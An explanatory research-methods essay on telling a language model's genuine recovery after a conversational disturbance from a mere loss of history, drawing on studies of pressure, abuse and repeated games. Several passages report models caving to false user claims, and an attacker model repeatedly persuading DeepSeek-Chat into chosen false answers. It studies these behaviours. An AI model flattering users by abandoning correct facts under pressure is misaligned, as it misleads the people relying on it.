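# Separating genuine recovery from context reset in multi-turn model experiments

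## What does a language model carry from one turn to the next?

In a multi-turn experiment, researchers exchange several messages with a language model and look at how something early in the conversation affects what comes later. A language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with other software around them. In many of these experiments, the early event is a disturbance, such as the user insisting on a falsehood, insulting the model or betraying it in a game. After examining the later replies, the researchers often report that the model held firm or went back to normal.

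That result can come about in two ways. The model may have received the earlier messages together with the new one and replied as it would have without them, or the earlier messages may have been missing from the text it received, so they could not have affected its reply. The replies can be identical in both cases, and telling the cases apart takes some knowledge of how chat software works.

### How a program sends a conversation

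A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Once a company has deployed the model, those numbers stay fixed during a conversation, whatever the user types. In their textbook, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the model as a function without memory:

f(p) → a

Here p is the prompt, meaning all the input text, and a is the answer. The function stores nothing from earlier calls, so whatever the second call needs from the first has to be in the second prompt.

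A language model can give different replies to the same text. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word, coded as a number), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, give this randomness as one reason to doubt that such a system has stable traits at all. It also means that a single changed reply in an experiment is weak evidence that anything carried over from an earlier turn.

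A model receives a conversation as one long string of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to widely used software for running open models, describes how the string is built. The software joins a list of messages, each labelled with its writer, using special marker tokens, and usually adds a marker that opens the model's next reply. The model then continues the string. Markers differ even between models built on the same base, and using the wrong ones makes performance much worse, so a researcher who pastes an old conversation together by hand can change the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the disturbance.

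A language model starts every call from what the developer Simon Willison, in *How coding agents work*, calls "the same blank slate". A chat program appears to remember earlier turns because it resends the whole conversation each time the user adds a message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* likewise tells developers whose programs call Claude through that interface to send the full history with each request by default.

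The table shows the text the model receives at each of the first three calls in an invented conversation about the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. It omits the markers and puts the model's earlier replies in italics.

| Call | Text sent with the full history | Text sent when each round goes alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the capital of Australia? | What is the capital of Australia? |
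| 2 | What is the capital of Australia? *Canberra.* No, it is Sydney. I am certain of it. | No, it is Sydney. I am certain of it. |
| 3 | What is the capital of Australia? *Canberra.* No, it is Sydney. I am certain of it. *You are right, the capital is Sydney.* How many people live there? | How many people live there? |

If each message is sent alone, the second has no earlier statement to contradict, and the third asks about a place that hasn't been named. Anyone reading the replies would notice. The missing history is harder to notice when a message makes sense by itself. For example, if turn 4 asks for the best month to visit and turn 5 repeats "What is the capital of Australia?", the fifth call, sent alone, is identical to the first, so turn 2 cannot have influenced a reply of "Canberra". Test questions tend to be self-contained because researchers want to score the same item before and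 after.

Companies also offer to store the conversation history on their own servers. With Anthropic's message threads, a feature still in beta, a program sends only the new messages. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes a similar arrangement in which the program sends an identifier for the previous response. Server storage changes where the text is kept between calls but doesn't change the model, and OpenAI still bills every earlier token in the chain as input on each call. It does make it easier for an experimenter to leave out the history by mistake, because a script that sends only the newest message is correct with server storage and wrong without it, and the two versions look almost alike. Threads also expire, in Anthropic's case five minutes after the last request.

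The input token count is an easy way to check whether each request includes the conversation history. In Anthropic's examples, a request containing only the greeting "Hello, Claude" has 12 input tokens, and a request containing that greeting, a reply and a new question has 30. If the total input stays flat from turn to turn, the requests probably don't include the history.

Caching saves money but adds no information about earlier turns. Providers keep the calculations for text they have recently processed and charge less when the next request begins with the same text. The saved calculations cover only text that is already part of the new request.

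Because the history is only text, whoever runs the program can edit it. Anthropic tells developers that they can write Claude's earlier replies in a request themselves. Perrier and Bennett conclude from this sort of freedom that any apparent persistence depends on how somebody curates, summarises or appends the earlier outputs, and is not a property of the model itself. That is a fair warning about identity, but the freedom to edit the history also makes controlled experiments possible, since a researcher can run one conversation twice and change only turn 2.

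### Where an earlier turn can leave a trace

If the weights do not change, turn 2 can affect turn 5 only through something outside them, and there are five places to look for it.

1. The history itself, which the program sends again with every message.
2. A summary of the history, which replaces the original when a conversation grows too long, a step that Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* describes under the name of compaction.
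3. A memory store that spans sessions, such as the directory of files in Anthropic's *Building agents for financial services*, which the model can read and update through a tool in any later conversation.
4. The notes that an agent (a model that software runs in a loop, with tools) writes for itself: Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code loads up to 200 lines of notes from previous sessions into each new conversation.
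5. Files, databases and anything else that the agent has changed, because the commands it runs on a computer have results that remain when the conversation is over.

Starting a new chat removes the history and its summary, but memory stores, notes and altered files remain and can carry the earlier disturbance into the new conversation.

Researchers cannot always inspect these places. OpenAI's servers produce a compacted history that carries earlier state and reasoning forward in fewer tokens, but in a form that people are not meant to read. If the Canberra conversation were compacted this way, nobody could check whether the user's insistence on Sydney had survived. A saved transcript can also be misleading, because it may contain turns, or parts of turns, that the model did not receive. Under Anthropic's *Context editing*, the server edits the history before the prompt reaches Claude, while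 the developer's program keeps the complete version.

Many current models also produce reasoning before they reply. Anthropic strips this text from later turns on some models and keeps it on others. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, in a version from June 2026, describes the reasoning as discarded between steps, but OpenAI's newer guidance describes a setting that restores the available reasoning from all earlier turns on models that support it. This could matter a good deal in these experiments. In turn 2, a model might concede in its reply that the capital is Sydney after reasoning that contains the words "the capital is Canberra, but the user seems upset". Whether that sentence is still in the prompt at turn 5 depends on the model and the setting, and a transcript of visible messages doesn't show whether it is.

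### The terms, applied to one conversation

A *turn*, or round, is one message to the model and the model's reply. The *history* is the earlier messages and replies in the same conversation. The *context* is all the text the model receives when it produces a reply. It can include instructions, notes and search results as well as the history, and its maximum size is called the context window.

In the Canberra conversation, the model correctly names the capital in turn 1. In turn 2, the user insists that it is Sydney, and the model agrees. Turns 3 and 4 cover population and travel, and in turn 5 the user asks for the capital again. The *disturbance* is the earlier turn or turns whose lasting effect the researchers are testing, which here is turn 2.

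The *baseline* is how the model behaves in a matched conversation without the disturbance. This conversation also has five turns, but something harmless replaces the user's insistence. The answer in turn 1 is not a suitable baseline, since a model may answer differently in turn 5 merely because the conversation is longer. The textbook answer is also unsuitable. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) compares each disturbed conversation with a clean one on the same question because some wrong answers are already plausible to a model before anyone argues for them.

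*Carryover* is any effect of an earlier turn on behaviour in a later one. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 97 of 100 undisturbed runs end with "Canberra" at turn 5, but only 60 of 100 disturbed runs do. The carryover at that turn is 37 percentage points. A wrong answer is the most obvious form of carryover, but an added apology would also count, as would a drop in the probability of "Canberra" too small to change the reply. *Persistence* is how long and how strongly carryover lasts. To measure it, a researcher would also ask the question at turn 10 or turn 20 and see how much of the gap remained.

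A *context reset* is the removal of the history from the context, either on purpose or as a side effect of how the experiment is run. Opening a new chat for turn 5 resets the context, and so does using a script that sends turn 5 alone, even if the script's author believes the conversation is continuing.

*Truncation* means dropping the oldest part of the history when it exceeds a set length. OpenAI offers an automatic setting that drops items from the beginning of the conversation when the input is too big for the context window; by default, the request fails with an error. Anthropic's *Context windows* mentions that chat applications can also drop the oldest text on a rolling basis. Experimenters often set much shorter limits. If the program keeps only the two most recent turns, the user's insistence is gone by turn 5, but the reply from turn 3, with its population figure for Sydney, is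 still there. Truncation can therefore remove the disturbance but leave some of its effects in the history.

A *reset instruction* is a message that asks the model to disregard earlier turns, which remain in the context. For example, "Forget what I said about Sydney" adds another mention of Sydney to the context. Shnaidman reports a case in which a reset instruction fails. A model correctly answers that toads are technically frogs, then changes its answer when the user insists that they are different species. The user then asks it to reset the conversation and answer only from factual knowledge, but the model repeats the wrong answer.

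*Recovery* is a return to baseline while the disturbance is still available to the model. In the example, the model would have to answer "Canberra" at turn 5 in about 97 of 100 runs with turn 2 still in the context. A disturbance can also be available outside the context. If the agent wrote "user says capital is Sydney" in a notes file it can open at any time, the disturbance is available even in a new chat.

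### Why the difference matters

Claims that a model resists manipulation, or calms down after distressing material, are about how it responds to earlier turns, so runs that omit those turns cannot support them. If the experimenter sends turn 5 alone, the result shows only that the model answers "Canberra" when nobody has argued otherwise, which turn 1 already showed.

Dropping the conversation history by mistake can reverse a finding. Shnaidman tested seven open-weight models on two sets of factual questions, fourteen combinations in all, and counted a model as recovered only if several measures of its behaviour returned close to baseline. Models recovered in all fourteen combinations when the history containing the pressure was removed. When the history stayed in place and a retraction, a stronger reset instruction or a request that the model verify its own answer was added, they recovered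 in only two or three. A script that dropped the history by mistake would therefore have shown recovery in every combination, even though the models mostly do not recover while the history remains.

If a product clears the context and the next reply is correct, the user is better off, wherever the answer came from. Shnaidman's results are a decent argument for building products that way. But the improvement then comes from the software around the model, and it lasts only as long as that software keeps dropping the history.

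*How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) shows how much that one choice can change behaviour. The researchers had 100 agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate. Every prompt included a record of the agent's past encounters with each neighbour, and the researchers varied the number recorded from zero to three. Agents cooperated about 90% of the time with no record, 26% with a record of one encounter and 8% with three. Someone who ran only the version without a record could have concluded that these agents were forgiving. Even in that version, each prompt contained the agent's cumulative score and its neighbours' current choices, so an earlier betrayal could still affect a later decision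 by lowering the score.

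## When does a return to baseline show only missing memory?

Suppose researchers press a model towards a wrong answer in round 3, then ask the question again without pressure in round 4. Whether round 3 still affects the model depends on the difference between two averages:

effect on round 4 = E[Y | context with the disturbance] − E[Y | context without it]

Y is the score of the reply in round 4, here 1 for the wrong answer and 0 for anything else. E is the expected value, the average over a great many runs, so here it is the share of runs that give the wrong answer. The model's earlier replies vary from run to run, so each average covers many slightly different contexts.

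### An effect that is zero by construction

If the program sends round 4 by itself, both averages describe a model replying to the same text. They are equal, so the effect is zero. This holds for every model and every disturbance, and the researchers could have written down the result before running anything. Cai (2026), in *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion*, puts the step in an equation, slightly simplified here:

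reply = M(Φ(H) ⊕ p) = M(p)

M is the model under test, H is the history, p is the newest message, ⊕ joins two texts, and Φ is a reset that empties the history.

Suppose a model gives the wrong answer in 10% of runs in every round without pressure, and in 60% of runs under pressure in round 3. In round 4, the error rate is 10% if the round runs alone and 45% if it runs with the full history. Running round 4 alone just measures the baseline again, so only the 45% is evidence about recovery. It shows that 35 of the 50 percentage points added by the pressure remain one round later.

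If round 4 is run alone, the result should be 10% whether the effect of the pressure on this model wears off at once or lasts for fifty rounds. That result is therefore not evidence for either possibility.

With 100 runs in each group and a true rate of 10% in both, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 8 points. A much larger gap in an experiment without history would suggest that the earlier turn reached the model through a memory store or a bug in the script.

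The argument requires the later text to be identical, and leaving out the history doesn't guarantee that. In Cai's experiment, a second language model acts as the attacker, and in some versions it has a memory of its earlier attempts and revises its next message based on them. A refusal in turn 1 then changes the message the target model receives in turn 2, even though the target has no history of its own.

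A fresh call can also include the full history. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players contributed to a shared pool over ten rounds, with a possible catastrophe if the pool fell short. In every round, each model received a prompt with the rules and the full record of everyone's contributions. If a partner gave nothing in round 2, that was still in the prompt for round 10. To judge such a study, a reader needs to know what text the program sent much more than whether the session was new.

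Leaving out the history also hides differences between models, because every model then has zero carryover. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that put a model's output from turn 1 into the prompt for turn 2. The models reacted very differently to the added text, and these differences were largely invisible without it.

### What "scored independently" can mean

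"Scored independently" can mean at least three things when a paper uses it to describe its rounds. If it means that the model answered each round without the earlier rounds in its context, the paper has no evidence about recovery.

A return to baseline can also mean that the model had the history but the judge read one reply at a time. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, ran five-turn conversations in which a user with a harmless request became steadily more abusive. The history accumulated, but the three language models judging the replies saw only one user message and one reply at a time. The model could still have recovered, because the abuse was in its context when it replied. But the judges could have missed some carryover. They marked whether a reply contained task-related work, which does not establish that the work was for the user's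 original task.

In 4 of the 384 escalating conversations, the model wrote at turn 4 that it would not continue and gave no way to resume. The program sent turn 5 anyway, and the model repeated the announcement in only one of the four conversations. Missing memory can't explain the change in the other three, because the abuse and the model's announcement were both still in the context. But three conversations are very few, and a reply that no longer ends the conversation may still differ from baseline. As Guey and colleagues point out, the design also doesn't separate the effect of the accumulated history from that of the changing wording of the prompts.

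The remaining meaning is statistical. The analysis treats every round as a separate observation, although rounds from one conversation tend to resemble each other. In an invented example, 100 conversations have five scored rounds each, and replies from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.6. The usual correction divides the 500 replies by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.6 = 3.4, which leaves the equivalent of about 147 independent replies. The margin of error around an overall rate of 45% then grows from roughly 4 percentage points to 8. Researchers who skip the correction can mistake a chance gap between disturbed and undisturbed conversations for carryover. When they compare two rounds of the same conversations, ignoring the correlation instead makes the margin too wide and can hide a real change.

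Huynh and colleagues avoided the problem by treating the game as the unit of analysis, since players in one game share a history. They computed their margins of error by repeatedly drawing whole games at random and recalculating the result each time.

### What studies with fresh rounds can claim

Cai tested whether an attacker could get DeepSeek-Chat to give a chosen false answer to 50 factual questions, such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. The attacker had eight turns per question, and DeepSeek-Chat started each turn with no memory of the earlier ones. The simplest attacker, which also did not remember its earlier attempts, succeeded at least once on 48 of the 50 questions. This is evidence that a single message can elicit a chosen false answer, which is worrying because a real attacker can also open eight new chats.

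Cai also claims that a model that has refused once tends to keep refusing to stay consistent, which Cai calls refusal inertia, and that ordinary multi-turn tests therefore make models look safer than they are. This may be true, but supporting it requires a comparison group in which the target keeps its history, and the experiment has none. History could also have the opposite effect, since Shnaidman's models mostly kept giving the wrong answer while the earlier pressure remained in their context.

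Repeated tries alone can produce the 96% success rate, so the rate doesn't show that the target wore down over the eight turns. If each message had a one-in-three chance of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in eight would be 1 − (2/3)⁸, or about 96%. The target saw each message with no memory of the earlier ones, so they could not have worn it down.

In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) repeated a study of human participants, with models playing 341 of them. In each round, a model rated its belief in a statement, saw other people's ratings, rated the statement again and chose whom to follow. It remembered the earlier stages of a round but nothing from previous rounds. The main finding was that most of the twelve models moved towards the people around them more than humans did. The design supports this finding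 because it concerns change within a round, but doesn't test whether such a shift would last into the next round. The researchers suggest adding memory across rounds in future work.

They had practical reasons for the choice. Full histories might not have fitted into the smaller models' context windows, and a bad reply in one round could have spoiled the next. But a study of persistence would want to measure that kind of carryover. The human participants did go through the rounds in sequence, so some of the gap between people and models in later rounds could come from memories that only the people had.

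Proma and colleagues count each persona's three rounds as separate samples, 1,023 in all. Removing the history stops one reply from influencing another, but the samples are still not fully independent because each persona appears three times.

Papers sometimes leave it unclear whether the model could see the earlier conversation when it was tested. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) argued with six models over several turns and asked a yes-or-no question after each persuasive message. They sensibly kept the question and answer out of the conversation so that repeated checks could not influence later turns. However, an appendix describes the check as asking the original question again "without persuasion context". If this is literally true, the model received the same text as at the start, and its answer could change only by chance.

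The results make the literal reading very unlikely. On one set of general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, kept only 4.3% of its initially correct answers through four turns of persuasion. Chance is very unlikely to explain that, so the persuasion must have reached the model in some form. But the ambiguity is harmless only because the effect is so large. If the models had kept their answers, that would have implied resistance under only one of the two descriptions, and readers would have needed the exact text of the request to know which one applied.

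### Other reasons for a return to baseline

Suppose instead that a run in the invented experiment described as having the full history had also given 10% wrong answers in round 4. Missing history could still explain this, because the description could be wrong, but there would be four other possible explanations.

| Explanation | What would single it out |
|---|---|
| The pressure never moved the model | Round 3 already matches the baseline |
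| The pressure left the context | The text of the round 4 request lacks round 3, and wrong answers rise when the researchers put it back |
| The pressure is present, but its influence has faded | Wrong answers fall as the researchers add neutral turns after round 3 |
| New instructions or evidence overrode the pressure | Wrong answers fall in runs with the new message and stay high in otherwise identical runs without it |
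| The change was noise | A fresh batch of runs does not reproduce it |

A model that never moved from its baseline resisted the disturbance and had nothing to recover from. It may also resist only some kinds of disturbance. In *Firm or Fickle?* (2025), accuracy stayed fairly stable when the researchers repeated one type of misleading message, but Claude and Qwen models became much less accurate when the messages varied.

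In games, a model that cooperates out of fixed habit can appear to forgive. Of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested, four contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even at zero risk, when contributing could only lose them money. Two kept contributing alongside scripted partners after the outcome was settled. If a model gives the same amount whatever its partners do, its cooperation after a betrayal reveals little about how it responds to betrayal. Researchers would first have to show that the betrayal changed its play.

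A disturbance can drop out of the context on a schedule that readers overlook. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of repeated games, each player's prompt includes only a set number of recent rounds. If that number is three, a betrayal in round 5 appears in the prompts for rounds 6 to 8 but not round 9. A player that starts cooperating again in round 9 might have forgiven the betrayal, but the timing suggests that the missing record is the cause. Showing more rounds would help distinguish these explanations.

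Fading is hard to establish. In the invented example, wrong answers fell from 60% to 45% between rounds 3 and 4 with the full history. But the pressure was in the newest message in round 3 and one message back in round 4. The fall may show only that models respond more to the newest message, and the remaining 35 points might then persist for a long time. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) sets a stricter test, counting a stance as persistent if the model still expresses it after several unrelated turns. It also uses a neutral opening conversation as a comparison, because the choice of starting text alone could substantially change how its agents later behaved on the web.

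Longer conversations can also affect accuracy, so researchers need to separate the effect of a disturbance's content from the effect of its length. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026), a study of models that take images and text, compares three versions of a conversation to do this. One adds a new persuasive paragraph in every round, another adds a neutral paragraph of the same length, and the third has a single persuasive paragraph in round 1. The third version is the most useful for studying persistence because later rounds add no new pressure. However, its later prompts are shorter than those in the neutral version, so comparing those two still mixes the effects of content and length.

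Overriding the pressure is easy to confuse with removing it from the context, because a researcher might call either one a reset. If a correction returns the model to baseline while the pressure is still in the context, that counts as recovery, but the recovery depends on someone supplying the correction. A researcher could measure how much the correction contributed by forking the conversation and sending the correction in one continuation and a neutral message in the other.

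Noise is most misleading when researchers choose which runs to follow based on earlier results. If they follow the runs that went worst in round 3, some improvement in round 4 is likely even if nothing has changed. This effect is called regression to the mean.

### Leaving the history out on purpose

Researchers sometimes have good reason to run rounds without history. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a demographic label changes how a model behaves in a discussion. Two agents running on the same model discussed a question, one with an identity such as "You are a Black physician" and the other with none. In each round after the first, the agents saw the question and the previous round's replies, with nothing to mark which reply was their own. The researchers measured how often an agent that had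 disagreed with its partner switched to the partner's answer, then compared setups that differed only in the label.

With a full history, a difference in round 5 could come from the label or from anything that happened in rounds 1 to 4. Models also tend to stick to what they have already said, which could hide the label's effect. A full history also creates many more conversations to test. If each round offers one choice between two options, ten rounds make 1,024 possible versions. The restricted design let Tang and colleagues collect 8 million transcripts from eight models. In ten combinations of model and label, the effect was statistically significant on all three sets of questions, and in all ten the label made the agent less likely to switch.

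This seems a good tradeoff for a question about labels. Forked conversations could keep the history and still vary only the label, but they would cost more to run, and the results would depend on which histories the researchers happened to save. Without the history, however, the study cannot show how the effects build up over a long conversation, which Tang and colleagues leave to future work. Their term "position persistence" means holding an answer from one round to the next, so it shouldn't be read as evidence that an earlier disturbance lasts. The agents never see a remark from two rounds back, but it can still influence them indirectly by shaping the replies they see from the last round.

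### When the system recovers and the model does not

A reset that brings a product back to baseline is a real remedy, because the system (the model and the software around it) has recovered, even if the model would have kept giving wrong answers with the conversation history in place.

*No Reset* (2026) gives some indication of how much a reset can affect performance, although the only disturbance it tests is the build-up of earlier work. It compares agents that did each task in isolation with agents that did a sequence of tasks in one continuing session. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro scored similarly in isolation, between 50.4% and 53.8%. In a continuing session, DeepSeek v4 Pro lost between 5.3 and 6.3 percentage points in each of three settings, while the other two held steady on average. The margins of error were calculated by resampling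 whole sequences, so they account for dependence between tasks.

A company using DeepSeek v4 Pro for such work could therefore expect to regain about six points by starting a new session for each task. This gain would not show that the model had become better at coping with long sessions, because the company would no longer be using them. The difference between the three models did not appear in their scores in isolation, so a buyer who needs one continuing session would have to test for it directly.

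Resets can also remove useful information. In the Canberra conversation, clearing the context would remove the false claim about Sydney along with anything useful the user had said about travel dates. *No Reset* reports that adjusting the size of the context window could not by itself resolve the trade-offs of continuing sessions. Software that clears the context after every task doesn't need anyone to detect a problem first. If it resets only when someone notices a problem, it recovers only in those cases, so a fair test would include the disturbances that nobody caught.

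## Which comparisons show that an earlier turn still matters?

Keeping the history in the context lets researchers observe recovery, but they still need a comparison to interpret a later reply. The easiest comparison is with an earlier reply from the same conversation. In the Canberra example, a researcher would compare the answer at turn 5 with the answer at turn 1 and attribute any change to the user's insistence at turn 2.

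But the conversation is longer by then, which already makes turn 1 a poor baseline, and the user's repeated question may hint that the first answer was wrong. Such changes can also hide an effect. On a harder question, the pressure might lower the model's score by ten points, while seeing its own correct answer from turn 1 might raise it by ten. The before-and-after comparison would then show no change.

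### Lessons from the crossover trial

Medical researchers often compare treatments within the same person, and their standard design removes some of these problems. In a crossover trial, every participant receives both treatments in turn, and chance decides who starts with which. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, illustrate the design with ten participants, five in each group. The average scores are:

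| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 30.6 (on A) | 21.0 (on B) |
| B, then A | 22.2 (on B) | 30.0 (on A) |

Subtracting each person's B score from their A score gives an average difference of 8.7 (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 10.2). Lasting differences between people cancel out because each person is compared with themselves. A general drift between the two periods, called a period effect, also cancels out because half the participants took A first and half took B first.

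Carryover does not cancel out. If some of treatment A is still active in period 2, the group that received A first scores too high on B, and A looks less effective than it is. The usual precaution is a washout period, a pause long enough for the first treatment to wear off. Penn State's *15.2*, a lesson from an online statistics course, gives five half-lives of the drug as an example. No pause is long enough if the first treatment has permanently changed the person, for instance by damaging their liver or teaching them something.

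The scores provide very little evidence about carryover. In the example, A beats B by 8.4 points in period 1 and by 9.0 in period 2. That 0.6-point difference is the only possible sign of carryover in the table, and it could have other causes. A might work slightly better in period 2 regardless of what people took in period 1. Or the second group might happen to include people who score higher on everything, since its two averages add up to 52.2 and the first group's add up to 51.6, also a difference of 0.6. Reed calls this kind of confounding the most serious criticism of the design. Senn and Hildebrand, in *Crossover trials, degrees of freedom, the carryover problem and its dual*, describe carryover as just one form of interaction between period and treatment.

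Reed describes a larger design that adds two groups that take the same treatment twice, AA and BB. Researchers can then compare the AB group with the BB group in period 2, when both take B and only their earlier treatment differs. A study of persistence needs the same kind of comparison.

### Why a failed carryover test proves little

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, worked out what a two-period experiment estimates when there is carryover. Their main example is a survey that asks people about government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order. Let τ be the true effect of the wording and δ the gap between the average carryover in the two orders. The three possible estimates are:

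- from period 1 alone: τ
- from period 2 alone: τ + δ
- from both periods pooled: τ + δ/2

Carryover that is equal in both orders doesn't bias the pooled result. Unequal carryover biases it by half the difference between the two carryover effects, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without reducing that bias.

Many researchers test whether the carryover gap, δ, is zero and pool the periods if the test does not detect a gap. Liu and Zhang show that this test is usually weaker than the test for the treatment effect. With the 453 people in the welfare survey, a researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting a wording effect of 0.20 points on the three-point scale, but the carryover gap would have to reach 0.34 points for the same chance. When Liu and Zhang altered the data to create a carryover gap of 0.20 points, the test did not detect it.

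Using such a test to choose the analysis also makes the reported margins of error too narrow. In calculations for this survey, intervals that should contain the true effect 95% of the time contained it 92.4% of the time when there was no gap and 43.3% of the time when the gap was 0.19 points.

They recommend asking how large the gap would have to be to overturn the result:

smallest damaging gap = 2 × (1 − 1.96/|t|) × pooled estimate

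Here t is the pooled estimate divided by its standard error. If t is 6, the gap would have to be 1.35 times the estimated effect to damage the conclusion. Across eight papers, the estimated gap averaged about 0.35 times the effect, and the gap needed to damage the conclusion averaged about 1.17 times the effect, so most of the conclusions look safe. Liu and Zhang still favour within-subject experiments, as long as researchers explain why they expect the gap to be small.

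These researchers treat carryover as a nuisance, but measuring it is the purpose of a recovery study, so the test's weakness matters even more there. If later replies do not differ significantly from baseline, the test has failed to detect carryover. A small experiment can easily produce that result even when the earlier turn still has a sizeable effect.

Researchers often don't account for carryover. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, reviewed 67 experiments in which people tried different programming tools or methods. Only about 3% modelled carryover, although every paper cited guidelines that recommend doing so. Medical trials don't seem much better. Of the 83 glaucoma trials that Li and colleagues reviewed, 41% reported a washout and 10% mentioned testing for carryover.

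### What changes when the subject is a model

Washout is often impossible in the software experiments because participants would have to unlearn a technique. With a language model, a context reset is an exact washout and takes no effort, as long as no memory store or altered file survives. Researchers who only want to compare two prompts should therefore run each prompt in its own context. A study of recovery can't use a reset for washout because it would remove the disturbance too.

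Copying is the more useful advantage here because a saved conversation can continue from exactly the same text with A and then B, and separately with B twice. A patient cannot do both, so trials have to compare different groups of people and rely on random assignment to make them similar.

Studies of question order show how strongly earlier text can affect later answers. Question order affects people too. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, 18 pairs of two-option questions in both orders. After the first question, Kang made two copies of the conversation, wrote "yes" as the model's reply in one and "no" in the other, and asked the second question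 in both. Kang then measured the probability of each answer and weighted each copy by how likely the model was to give that first reply.

Question order had a large effect in most pairs. The shifts on the two questions added up to more than 30 percentage points in 14 of the 18 pairs and less than 3 in the other four. In one pair, the model had a 39% probability of answering "yes" to both questions in one order and was almost certain to answer "no" to both in the other.

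However, 39% is an average over two versions of the test. The options were labeled A and B, and Kang swapped the letters to test whether they mattered. The probability of two yeses was about 68% with one assignment and 9% with the other, so a study that used only one would have reported either a huge order effect or a modest one. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the model was also nearly certain of most of its answers, so these effects mostly come from answers flipping outright rather than shifting gradually.

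Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, had Gemini 3.5 Flash answer 36 survey questions as each of 1,141 invented Koreans. All the questions arrived in one message, so the study tests the effect of earlier text, not earlier turns. Shuffling the questions raised the share of personas who said they used short-form video from 33.4% to 60.1%. When Kim and Cho ran the fixed order three times on the same day, no result moved by more than 2.8 points, so chance cannot explain the shift of nearly 27 points.

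Neither study isolates the lasting effect of a single turn. Reordering the questions changes what comes before the target question, but it also changes the target's position and, in a conversation, the model's earlier answer. To find out whether turn 2 matters at turn 5, a researcher has to keep the target question at turn 5 and change only turn 2.

### Forking the conversation

For the Canberra conversation, the procedure would look like this:

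1. Run turn 1 and save the exact text, along with the model version and all settings.
2. Make two copies. In one, the user insists in turn 2 that the capital is Sydney. In the other, the user writes something harmless of about the same length.
3. Let the model reply in both branches, then send both the same messages in turns 3 and 4.
4. Ask both branches for the capital in turn 5.
5. Repeat each branch many times from the saved text to see how much identical runs differ.
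6. Do the same with many other questions, and subtract each undisturbed result from that of its disturbed twin before averaging.

The edit in step 2 can be very small. *Lost with a Map* (2026) describes paired dialogues in which a user looking for a restaurant or hotel states a preference and later proposes a different one. The last message asks the system to apply the change in one version and to ignore it in the other. The original preference has the same wording and position in both versions, but it is out of date only in the first. Any difference in how much it influences the reply must therefore come from the final instruction.

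The later user messages also have to be identical across branches, so a simulated user can't improvise. If the model sounds apologetic in one branch, a second model playing the user might respond more gently there, and the difference between branches at turn 5 would include the effect of that gentleness. A fixed script can sound slightly unnatural after some replies, but that is acceptable when testing whether turn 2 matters.

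Researchers also need to generate new replies in both branches. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a study of mental health conversations, forked each conversation at the first seriously worrying chatbot reply and rewrote the user's message to be calmer. Because the study had selected bad replies, a second attempt could have been better through regression to the mean alone. The study therefore generated new branches from both the original message and the rewrite. To measure persistence, it estimated the gap between the branches and how that gap changed over later turns.

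A fork like this measures the total effect of the disturbance, including whatever the model wrote in response. If the model conceded in turn 2 that the capital was Sydney, that concession is also in the context at turn 5. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) isolates the effect of the model's own reply by replacing it with a neutral placeholder and replaying the same user messages. With agents, the researcher also has to restore any files or databases before starting the second branch.

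### The noise floor and paired comparison

The noise floor is how often two undisturbed runs with the same setup end differently through random sampling alone. If each run ends with "Canberra" 97% of the time, exactly one of the two runs will end with it in about 6% of pairs (2 × 0.97 × 0.03).

Disagreement is a poor measure of carryover, though. In the earlier made-up example, 97% of undisturbed runs and 60% of disturbed runs end with "Canberra". A disturbed run disagrees with an undisturbed one in about 41% of pairs, but two identical disturbed runs disagree in 48%. Someone who used 48% as the noise floor would conclude that the disturbance had no effect, although it lowered accuracy by 37 points. Comparing the shares of runs that end with "Canberra" is better, and the noise floor can then be used to judge how large a gap chance could produce.

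The floor also differs from one measure to another. Kim and Cho found that the share of personas using the metaverse rose from 1.6% to 3.3% under random order. This 1.7-point rise was statistically significant but smaller than their overall floor of 2.8 points, so they did not count it as clearly separate from run-to-run variation. But two of the fixed-order runs differed by only 0.3 points on that question, so a floor for that question alone might have been lower than the rise. In a conversation, the floor should come from the same turn as the comparison, because a random difference at turn 2 can lead to larger ones by turn 5.

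Some variation comes from the software rather than the model's random choices. In later checks, Kang found that generating many replies in one batch distorted the results on a newer software version, while generating them one at a time did not. If one branch runs in large batches and the other runs one reply at a time, or if a company updates its model between them, the resulting difference can look like carryover. Alternating between the branches, with identical settings, avoids most of this problem.

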